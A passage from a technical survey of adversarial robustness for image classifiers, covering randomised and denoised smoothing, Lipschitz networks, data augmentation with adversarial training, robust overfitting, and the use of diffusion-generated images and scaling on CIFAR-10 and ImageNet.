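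Sun and colleagues want researchers to replace the average with two measures: the best certified accuracy at each radius, over all values of σ, and the whole distribution of p across test images. One model is then clearly better only if, at every threshold from ½ to 1, more of its images have a p above that threshold. They accept that the newer training methods made real progress at large radii. In the table, CAT-RS certifies 15 percentage points more images than Gaussian training at radius 1, but its accuracy at radius 0 is six points lower, which the average doesn't show.

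### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing uses a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary pretrained classifier labels it, so the classifier doesn't have to be trained on noise. The certificate remains valid because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and pretrained classifier together can be treated as the base classifier.

Diffusion models suit this job because they learn to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. At step t, the model's usual input is an image scaled by √ᾱₜ plus noise of variance 1 − ᾱₜ, where ᾱₜ falls as t rises. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes how to choose the step whose noise matches σ by solving (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ = σ², with σ on the diffusion model's pixel scale. Multiplying the noisy copy by √ᾱₜ then makes it look like the model's usual input.

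On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at radius 1, while Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report 52.4% for a diffusion denoiser followed by a pretrained transformer. Some of that gain must come from the better classifier. Denoising has less of an advantage on CIFAR-10. With an off-the-shelf classifier and σ = 0.25, it certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 35.3% at 0.75, while CAT-RS certifies 58.8% and 48.2%.

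*Dual Randomized Smoothing* also chooses σ separately for each image. The certificate is valid only if σ stays the same throughout the certified ball, so a second smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system certified 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images at every reported radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1 certified more at radius 2. The fine-tuned system's advantage is covering the whole range alone, but it needs about 60% more computation.

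### Limiting sensitivity by design

Smoothing works by making the classifier less sensitive. For any network, averaging over noise ensures that Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. At σ = 0.25 this limit is 4, so a value of 2.33 needs a distance of at least 0.58 to reach zero, where the class no longer has a majority. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to introduce networks that have such a limit built in and so need no sampling.

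A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Suppose a network's list of scores is L-Lipschitz in l2, and the top score leads the runner-up by a margin M. Then

R = M / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because a change in the scores can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. Certifying 36/255, the usual small l2 radius in this field, requires a margin of 0.20.

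Ordinary networks have large margins but no useful limit on their sensitivity. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network has a margin of 10.2, but that margin vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24.

The limit for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' limits, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a limit of 1,024. This is usually far too pessimistic, since the direction that one layer stretches may be one that the next layer shrinks. Designers therefore try to make every layer orthogonal, so that it preserves all distances exactly. There are three main ways to do this:

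- **Penalise deviations.** Adding ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss pushes a weight matrix W towards orthogonality, but W may not get all the way there.
- **Generate the weights from free parameters.** For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training can change the angle freely.
- **Constrain the optimiser.** Each update multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix, so W stays orthogonal throughout training.

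The network still has to learn large margins. A common loss subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that score has to exceed every other class's score by at least that much.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the third approach in *LipNeXt*. Their network replaces convolutions with orthogonal matrices and one-pixel shifts of some channels, and ReLUs with absolute values on some channels. The table compares it with BRONet, a leading design from 2025, on CIFAR-10 at three l2 radii. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model.

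| Network | Parameters | Synthetic data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| | 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

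Synthetic data matters more here than the architecture. It raises BRONet's certified accuracy by 12 points at the largest radius, and with this data BRONet comes within a point of a LipNeXt network almost four times its size. Without synthetic data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowers certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to robust overfitting.

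ImageNet is much harder for these networks. A LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% of images at radius 36/255 but only 22.4% at radius 1, which is less than half the figure for denoised smoothing.

### Lipschitz networks for l-infinity

A linear unit is 1-Lipschitz in l-infinity only if the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier, the absolute values summed to 30.72. Networks of linear layers that meet this limit can't represent some simple 1-Lipschitz functions, such as the largest of several inputs.

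SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), solves this with units that add an offset to every input, take absolute values, sort them, and compute a weighted sum in which the weights' absolute values total at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, no sorted value does either, so the output also changes by at most ε. The certified radius is therefore half the margin.

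Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained SortNet on a mixture of 30% real and 70% generated images. The network reached 41.78% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from the 40.39% originally published and about six points above the interval-trained AD-CERT. The generated images acted partly as a regulariser. Without them, removing dropout (randomly switching off units during training) lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%, but the best network trained with them used no dropout.

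Adding more generated images soon stopped helping. For LOT, an l2 network, a million images raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 64.39% to 68.93%, and ten million raised it only to 69.03%. Altstidl and colleagues found that the gap between a model's training and test accuracy predicted well how much it would gain, which makes sense if the extra images mainly prevent overfitting.

### Comparison with interval bounds

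| Method | Guarantee | Computation per certificate | Norm it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-based training, then branch and bound | Certain | 12 to 47 seconds on average in Kaulen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests | l-infinity |
| Randomised smoothing | Wrong at most 0.1% of the time, at the usual setting | 10,000 to 100,000 classifications | l2 |
| Lipschitz network | Certain | One classification | l2, or l-infinity for SortNet |

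With an error rate of 0.1%, a test set of 10,000 images could include about ten false certificates. But smoothing works with any architecture. Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz limit, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Converting between norms allows a rough comparison of l2 and l-infinity certificates on CIFAR-10. An l-infinity budget of 2/255 fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.43. Smoothing with the easy-images method certifies 69.1% at radius 0.25 and 59.3% at 0.5, so at 0.43 it is probably close to AD-CERT's 65.08%. LipNeXt is further behind, with 55.8% at almost the same radius (108/255). An l-infinity budget of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74, where the best smoothed model in Sun and colleagues' tests certifies about 23%, well below both AD-CERT and SortNet. Conversely, an l-infinity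 certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.03.

A "certain" guarantee also depends on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the certifier for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz network. It certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius where attacks succeeded. More generally, the usual method for estimating a layer's limit approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, L is too small and every certified radius is too large.

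None of these certificates shows that an answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an image an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can also receive a certificate. If the certified radius exceeds the attacker's budget, the original image lies within that radius and the network gives it the same label, so the attack can't have changed the answer. But the attacker's budget is unknown in deployment, and the network may have misclassified the original image as well.

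## Do ordinary data augmentations protect against an adversary?

By itself, training on altered copies of images gives almost no protection against a strong attack. But a well-chosen augmentation can add several percentage points of robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training, where an attack perturbs each altered copy before the network learns from it.

The common augmentations work as follows:

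- **Cropping** pads the image with a border and cuts out a random window of the original size. It usually comes with random left-right flips.
- **Noise** adds a random amount to every pixel value.
- **Mixup** blends two images and their labels.
- **Cutout** blanks out a random square, and **CutMix** fills the hole with a patch from another image.
- **AugMix** puts one image through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotations and colour changes, and blends the results.

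Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define the blend of two examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) as

new x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

new y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Training draws λ at random between 0 and 1 for each blend. If λ is 0.6, a dog blended with a cat gets the label "60% dog, 40% cat". CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, mixes the labels in the same way but keeps every pixel from one image or the other:

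new x = M·x₁ + (1 − M)·x₂

Here M is 0 inside a random rectangle and 1 elsewhere. Each side of the rectangle is √(1 − λ) times the corresponding side of the image, so when λ is 0.6, the cat patch on a 32-by-32 image is about 20 pixels wide.

### Average changes and worst-case changes

Training with augmentation minimises the average loss over random changes, while adversarial training minimises the highest loss over all allowed changes. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier, random changes of 8/255 shift the score with a standard deviation of 0.017, while an attacker can shift it by 0.96. For any linear model, the attacker's maximum shift divided by this standard deviation equals the l1 norm of the weights divided by their l2 norm. This ratio is largest when all weights have the same size, as they do here, where it is √3,072, or about 55.

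For a picture with a score of 0.9, the boundary is 52 standard deviations away. The chance that random signs change its label is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, so no realistic number of augmented copies would include a successful attack. The random changes raise the picture's average logistic loss by about 0.00003, compared with 0.38 for the attacker, so training on the noisy copies is almost the same as training on the clean picture.

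Larger noise would help a little, but random changes would have to be 55 times larger to shift the score as much as the attacker does. They would then measure 443/255, which is more than the whole range of a pixel.

Something similar happens in deep networks, although they aren't linear. *AugMax* (2021) plotted the internal features of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network for three classes. AugMix spread each class over a wider region, while PGD examples clustered in a small region around the class boundaries.

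Augmentation helps with blur, bad weather and sensor noise. Yun and colleagues report that CutMix makes networks more resistant to corrupted inputs, and AugMix was designed to do the same. Fog may change a picture by far more than 8/255 per pixel, but it doesn't follow the network's gradient. A low average loss over similar changes is therefore good protection against fog, but very little evidence of a low maximum loss, which is what matters against an adversary.

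### Why the early claims for mixup shrank

Zhang and colleagues listed robustness to adversarial examples among mixup's benefits. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) gave this some theoretical support by proving that minimising an approximation of the mixup loss also minimises an upper bound on an approximate adversarial loss.

The result covers only small perturbations, typically those of single-step attacks, and doesn't establish whether mixup helps against PGD. It also starts from l2 perturbations, so it guarantees much less against l-infinity ones. Resistance to single-step attacks is weak evidence of robustness, since PGD can still break such a network completely.

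There is also reason to doubt that mixup protects against an adversary. It encourages a network to behave linearly between training examples, but the cat-and-dog classifier is already perfectly linear and an attacker can still fool it.

CIFAR-10 training normally includes random crops and flips, but the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench still has 0.0% robust accuracy. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five augmentation methods and found that the novel ones improved adversarial robustness only when combined with classical ones such as flips and rotations, and reduced it when used alone.

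### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training has a problem, robust overfitting, that augmentation might be expected to fix. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. Robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the robust loss on the training images kept falling. This decline is slower than the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, and it also affects networks that train on strong attacks.

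Robust accuracy peaked and then declined during training on every dataset tested. Further training of a released ImageNet model reduced its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 37.3% to 14.5%. Larger networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose that point and got 53.1% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18, almost the same as when they chose it on the test set (53.3%). Much of the apparent progress from new losses also disappeared when they compared those losses with early-stopped adversarial training. On the architecture and attack that the TRADES paper used, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES.

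Networks trained to the end with the augmentations Cutout and mixup had 51.2% and 50.9% robust accuracy, both below early stopping. Their best results during training were only 53.3% and 53.7%. Weak augmentation settings didn't prevent robust accuracy from falling later in training, and strong ones stopped the network from fitting the data well.

The basic augmentations still have some use. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) removed the usual crops and flips one at a time, and robust overfitting got worse each time. With no augmentation, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training.

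### Weight averaging makes CutMix useful

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation helps much more when combined with weight averaging. This keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

The network uses θ′ at test time, while training continues on θ. With τ at 0.999, the weights from 1,000 steps ago count about 37% as much as the current ones. In Rebuffi and colleagues' set-up, 1,000 steps is roughly ten epochs.

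They trained a wide residual network with the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with early stopping, and tested it with AutoAttack plus a further strong attack:

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix gives robust accuracy three points higher than cropping when the weights are averaged, but slightly lower when they are not. This explains why earlier experiments with augmentation were discouraging. On a much larger network the gain was about the same, from 57.17% to 60.07%, and clean accuracy rose too. On a ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

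Rebuffi and colleagues explain the interaction by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble. Adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, so averaging their weights is similar to averaging their predictions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With cropping, robust overfitting makes the later members worse. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training, but the individual predictions keep changing. Three snapshots from one CutMix run had nearly the same robust accuracy, yet on 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two didn't.

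The best averaging period for each augmentation supports this account. With cropping, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925, a much shorter period, and fell when the average included more of the overfitted weights, whereas with CutMix a longer period always helped.

Mixup gained only 0.91 points over cropping, and worked best with blends close to one of the original images. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches about 20 pixels wide, which change the image drastically. Rebuffi and colleagues hypothesise, plausibly, that blending destroys fine local detail that a robust classifier needs, whereas a pasted patch leaves the detail intact on both sides of its edge. The type of image also matters. CutMix gained only half a point on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where one picture can already contain several digits.

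### Augmentation designed for adversarial training

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, tried to work out which properties of an augmentation matter. They separated diversity, or how varied the altered images are, from hardness, which they define with a reference network adversarially trained on unaltered images:

hardness = robust accuracy on the original test images / robust accuracy on the altered test images

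If the reference network resists attack on 50% of the originals and 40% of the altered copies, the hardness is 1.25. To vary hardness alone, they applied each transformation in a fixed way, for example by keeping the Cutout square in the same place. They then varied the number of transformations, their positions and their strengths while keeping the average hardness fixed.

More diverse augmentations generally improved both clean and robust accuracy. Harder augmentations reduced robust overfitting and at first raised robust accuracy, but usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. When the augmentations became too hard, both accuracies fell even though overfitting kept shrinking, because the network could no longer fit the altered images.

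That point depends heavily on the network's size. The best Cutout square was 20 pixels wide for a ResNet-18 but only 8 for a much narrower network. AutoAugment, a set of transformations that an automated search selected for ordinary training, raised the ResNet-18's best robust accuracy from 48.21% to 49.15% but lowered the narrow network's from 45.11% to 42.62%.

Li and Spratling's own scheme, IDBH, combines four random steps: a flip, a crop moved to a random position, a change of colour or shape, and a blanked-out region. With IDBH, the ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 49.99% under AutoAttack at the end of training. The baseline with flips and crops peaked at 48.21% and ended at 42.46%. Augmentation without weight averaging can therefore slightly outperform early stopping. With weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation added, IDBH reached 52.46% on the ResNet-18 and 58.16% on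 a wide residual network.

Part of the earlier disagreement about augmentation came from weak tests. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* reported that AutoAugment improved robustness substantially, but Li and Spratling found that part of this gain appeared only because AutoAugment made the PGD attack less effective. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, AutoAugment's advantage over the early-stopped baseline was only half a point at the end of training.

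Other schemes also try to add diversity without making the task too hard:

- *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on one simply altered copy of each image together with several heavily altered ones. The simple copy keeps the network accurate on images like those it will meet at test time. With weight averaging, this reached 57.81% on RobustBench.
- *AROID* (2023) trains a second model that chooses an augmentation for each image as training proceeds, and rewards it for diversity and suitable hardness.
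- *AugMax* keeps AugMix's random operations but chooses the blending weights to maximise the loss. The search covers only blends of those operations, so it isn't a substitute for an attack on every pixel.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) gives further evidence that diverse augmentations help. It tested RandAugment, which picks transformations at random from a pool, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. With a single transformation in the pool, only changing the contrast improved robustness. Three of the other transformations clearly reduced robustness when used alone, but including them in the full pool helped.

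### Why vision transformers did better with less

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, normally need heavy augmentation to reach high clean accuracy. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that adversarial training worked better without it. They tested all 16 combinations of mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing (blanking out a region) on 100 ImageNet classes. Using all four gave 35.38% robust accuracy and 56.64% clean accuracy. Using only basic crops, flips and colour changes gave 39.22% and 66.78%.

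The effect was larger on the full ImageNet dataset at 4/255. Switching a small transformer to light augmentation raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.36% to 38.78%, and stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought it to 41.78%. Light augmentation also worked better for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which failed to train with the heavy recipe and reached 44.44% with the light one.

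Debenedetti and colleagues argue that adversarial training already regularises the network and demands a lot of its capacity, so heavy augmentation makes the task too hard. But Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, made heavy augmentation work on small networks by starting from weights that ordinary training had already produced. Their robust accuracies at 4/255, all from such a start, were:

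| Network | Crops only, 50 epochs | Heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | Heavy augmentation, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |

ConvNeXt benefited from heavy augmentation at once, but when Singh and colleagues tried to train it this way from random weights, training failed, so the starting point matters. The transformer gained nothing in 50 epochs and almost five points in 300. They conclude that it needs longer training to benefit, but this comparison has no 300-epoch run with crops only, so some or all of the gain could come from the extra training rather than the augmentation.

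Whether a network overfits or underfits its data explains most of the disagreement. A wide network trained for hundreds of epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images overfits, and CutMix helps. A small transformer trained from scratch on over a million ImageNet images underfits even with light augmentation, and CutMix makes this worse. The narrow network that AutoAugment harmed on CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern, which suggests that capacity and training time matter more than whether the network uses attention.

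## How much robustness do generated data and larger models buy?

CutMix helps a wide network because adversarial training overfits CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy with the same images, so the shortage of data is specific to robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explained this with a task simple enough to analyse exactly.

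### Why robustness takes more examples

The label y in this task is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d values. Value j has a normal distribution with mean y·θⱼ and standard deviation σ, where θ is an unknown list of numbers, typically about 1 in size. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier:

w = average of yᵢxᵢ

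Suppose d is 3,072, every θⱼ is +1 or −1, and σ is 4. With one training example, the noise in each weight is four times as large as the signal. On a clean input this noise mostly cancels across the 3,072 values, so the classifier is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

The noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack. An attacker who can change each input value by 0.5 lowers the margin by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise makes most of those absolute values larger. The average margin is 3,072 and the attack subtracts about 5,050, so the classifier is wrong about 98% of the time. With ten training examples, the noise shrinks by a factor of √10. The attack then subtracts about 2,000, and the error under attack falls to roughly 0.2%.

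Schmidt and colleagues proved that if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for a clean error of 1%, however large d is. They also proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of 1%, provided ε is at most ¼ and not vanishingly small. No learning method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is almost ½, about the same as always giving the same answer.

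Real images may be easier or harder than this. In a second task, where every value is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many examples, but one is still enough if each value is rounded to +1 or −1 before classifying. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which fits with the thresholds Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network. CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut, and an adversarially trained network fitted almost all the attacked training images but got only 47% of the attacked test images right.

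### Most of the extra examples need no labels

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts. One measures whether predictions stay the same under perturbation, and the other measures whether they are correct on clean inputs. Only the second needs labels.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a matching result for the Gaussian task. The labels needed to train a moderately accurate ordinary classifier are enough to train a robust one if the learner also has enough unlabelled inputs. The number of unlabelled inputs required grows at the same rate as the number of labelled ones in the fully labelled case, although the constant in the proof is 72 times larger. As in robust self-training, the ordinary classifier supplies the missing labels,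 and the learner then averages as before. An input with the wrong label contributes −θ instead of θ, so if two-thirds of the labels are right, the signal in the average is θ/3. This has the same direction as θ, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weight vector.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (Carmon et al., 2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Adversarial training on the combined set reached 62.5% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. Ordinary training on the combined set reached 96.4% on clean images but 0% under attack, so the extra images improved robustness only when the training loss accounted for adversarial perturbations.

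On SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly found that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

### Generated images

Most datasets don't come with a larger collection of similar pictures, and the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) therefore made the extra images with a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set.

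It isn't obvious that this should work, since the generator has seen nothing that the classifier couldn't see. But generated images can still fill the gaps between the training images. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from a diffusion model called DDPM and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. The neighbour was a training image 29.3% of the time and a test image 29.2% of the time, so the generator was not just copying its training data. For mixup blends, the neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. (Distance here means distance between a network's internal features, which is a rough measure.)

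Even very poor generated images help a little. Sampling from a normal distribution fitted to each class produces coloured blurs, yet mixing in 20% of these raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Gowal and colleagues explain this with a theorem about classifiers of unlimited capacity. It allows generated images to have a different distribution from real ones, as long as every kind of realistic image sometimes appears, the labels on realistic images are right, and the generator doesn't produce adversarial examples. A real network has limited capacity and uses some of it to fit the blurs, so better images should help it more.

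The current recipe comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*:

1. Train a diffusion model on the 50,000 training images and their labels. They used a newer design called EDM.
2. Ask it for up to 50 million images, specifying the class of each. The requested class becomes the label.
3. Fill each training batch with 20% real and 80% generated images.
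4. Train with the TRADES loss, which penalises predictions that change under attack, using ten attack steps and weight averaging.
5. Continue for about 2,000 epochs, where an epoch still means 50,000 images.

Over 2,000 epochs, the network sees each real image about 400 times but each generated image only once or twice. This nearly eliminates robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy. The table shows a moderately large residual network after 400 epochs, with accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

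| Generated images | At the best epoch | At the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Going from 1 million to 50 million generated images adds only about a point here, but 400 epochs of training use only about 15 million of them, so most of the largest set goes unseen. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Generated images also remove the need for the augmentations that helped before. With a million generated images, CutMix lowered robust accuracy by half a point compared with ordinary crops and flips.

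### The record on CIFAR-10

Two later papers scaled up this method. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used more images from three generators. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) kept Wang and colleagues' images but replaced the residual network with ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer with 2×2-pixel patches.

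| Source | Parameters | Distinct generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 267M | 100M | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 267M | 50M | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 366M | 300M | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 302M | 50M | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

In 2020, the architecture in the first two rows reached 57.14% without extra images. Generated data, larger networks and longer training have since added almost 18 points, far more than any change to the loss function has.

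Wu and colleagues' 74.97% still appears to be the highest published figure, although one of their tables gives it as 74.94%. RobustBench does not list their network and ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' first. One entry there scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowers this to 73.10%. The leaderboard may simply have stopped growing, as the CIFAR-10 entries that *VanillaBench* analysed in July 2026 all date from 2024 or earlier.

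Much of the latest gain came from longer training. After 2,000 epochs on the same 50 million images, ViT-L/2 had 72.17% robust accuracy, 1.5 points more than Wang and colleagues' residual network, and another 8,000 epochs added 2.8 points. A smaller transformer with 85 million parameters reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, also slightly better than the residual network. A generator removes the shortage of data that had made transformers seem a poor choice for small datasets.

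Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images, using the smaller transformer, 1,000 epochs and a 40-step PGD attack:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The 0.21-point drop from 90% to 100% is too small to show that real images are still useful, especially with one run per setting. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7% under AutoAttack. The real images still matter indirectly, because the generator learned from them. The 17-point gap at the other end of the table probably overstates the benefit of generated data, because these networks were trained without early stopping, and the one trained only on real images was the most vulnerable to robust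 overfitting.

Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy, but extra data doesn't always narrow the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in simple Gaussian and binary tasks, extra data can widen this gap before eventually narrowing it.

### Does image quality explain the gain?

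The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in a network's feature space. EDM has a lower, and therefore better, FID than DDPM (about 1.8 versus 3.2), and Wang and colleagues attribute their improvement to this difference. They matched Gowal and colleagues' architecture and training length and used half as many images, yet gained 4.6 points.

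Their own experiments suggest that quality matters mostly when it is bad. They varied it by changing the number of denoising steps, with a million images each time:

| Generator and number of steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class specified, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class specified, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class specified, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
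| No class specified, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Improving the FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added five points, and improving it further to 1.82 added only half a point. The last row has a better FID than the second but lower accuracy on both measures. Its labels were a classifier's predictions instead of the requested class, so more accurate labels may partly explain why the newer recipe works better.

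FID also fails to rank different kinds of generator by the robust accuracy they give. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15) but gave 58.17% robust accuracy against DDPM's 60.73%. StyleGAN2's images were more often near neighbours of one another, which suggests less variety.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that quality is the main factor. They cite earlier findings that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that training on generated images concentrates the information a classifier uses into fewer directions in its feature space. On the whole, the evidence suggests that variety and correct labels matter more than small improvements in realism.

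### Using the diffusion model's features

A diffusion model learns useful features as well as producing images, and Huang and colleagues train the classifier to imitate them. For each training image, they add a little noise to the clean version, pass it through a frozen diffusion model, and record its internal activations. A small extra network then maps the classifier's features for the attacked version into the same space, and the loss rewards similarity:

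loss = adversarial training loss − 1.2 · cosine similarity of the two sets of features

The diffusion model and the extra network are not needed after training, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a residual network's robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% without generated images, but only from 67.31% to 67.86% with 20 million of them. The benefits of the images and the features overlap, probably because both come from the same generator. The smaller transformer achieved the best CIFAR-10 result, 72.03%, after 2,000 epochs.

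The diffusion model's training seems to matter, not just the noisy inputs. Huang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 64.09% with the diffusion model, compared with 63.35% for the plain recipe. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy was 62.62%.

On ImageNet at 4/255, they started from the weights of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. The ConvNeXt-B results were:

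| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| With feature matching | 74.53% | 51.77% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% |

Here the two benefits do add up. The 56.42% is the paper's best ImageNet result, though the paper does not present it as a leaderboard record. Generated images helped much more than in Gowal and colleagues' 2021 experiment, where ImageNet robust accuracy rose only from 44.44% to 45.30%. The later study used both a better generator and a pretrained network, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

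### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scaling can go on CIFAR-10. They trained residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the test loss under attack:

loss = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

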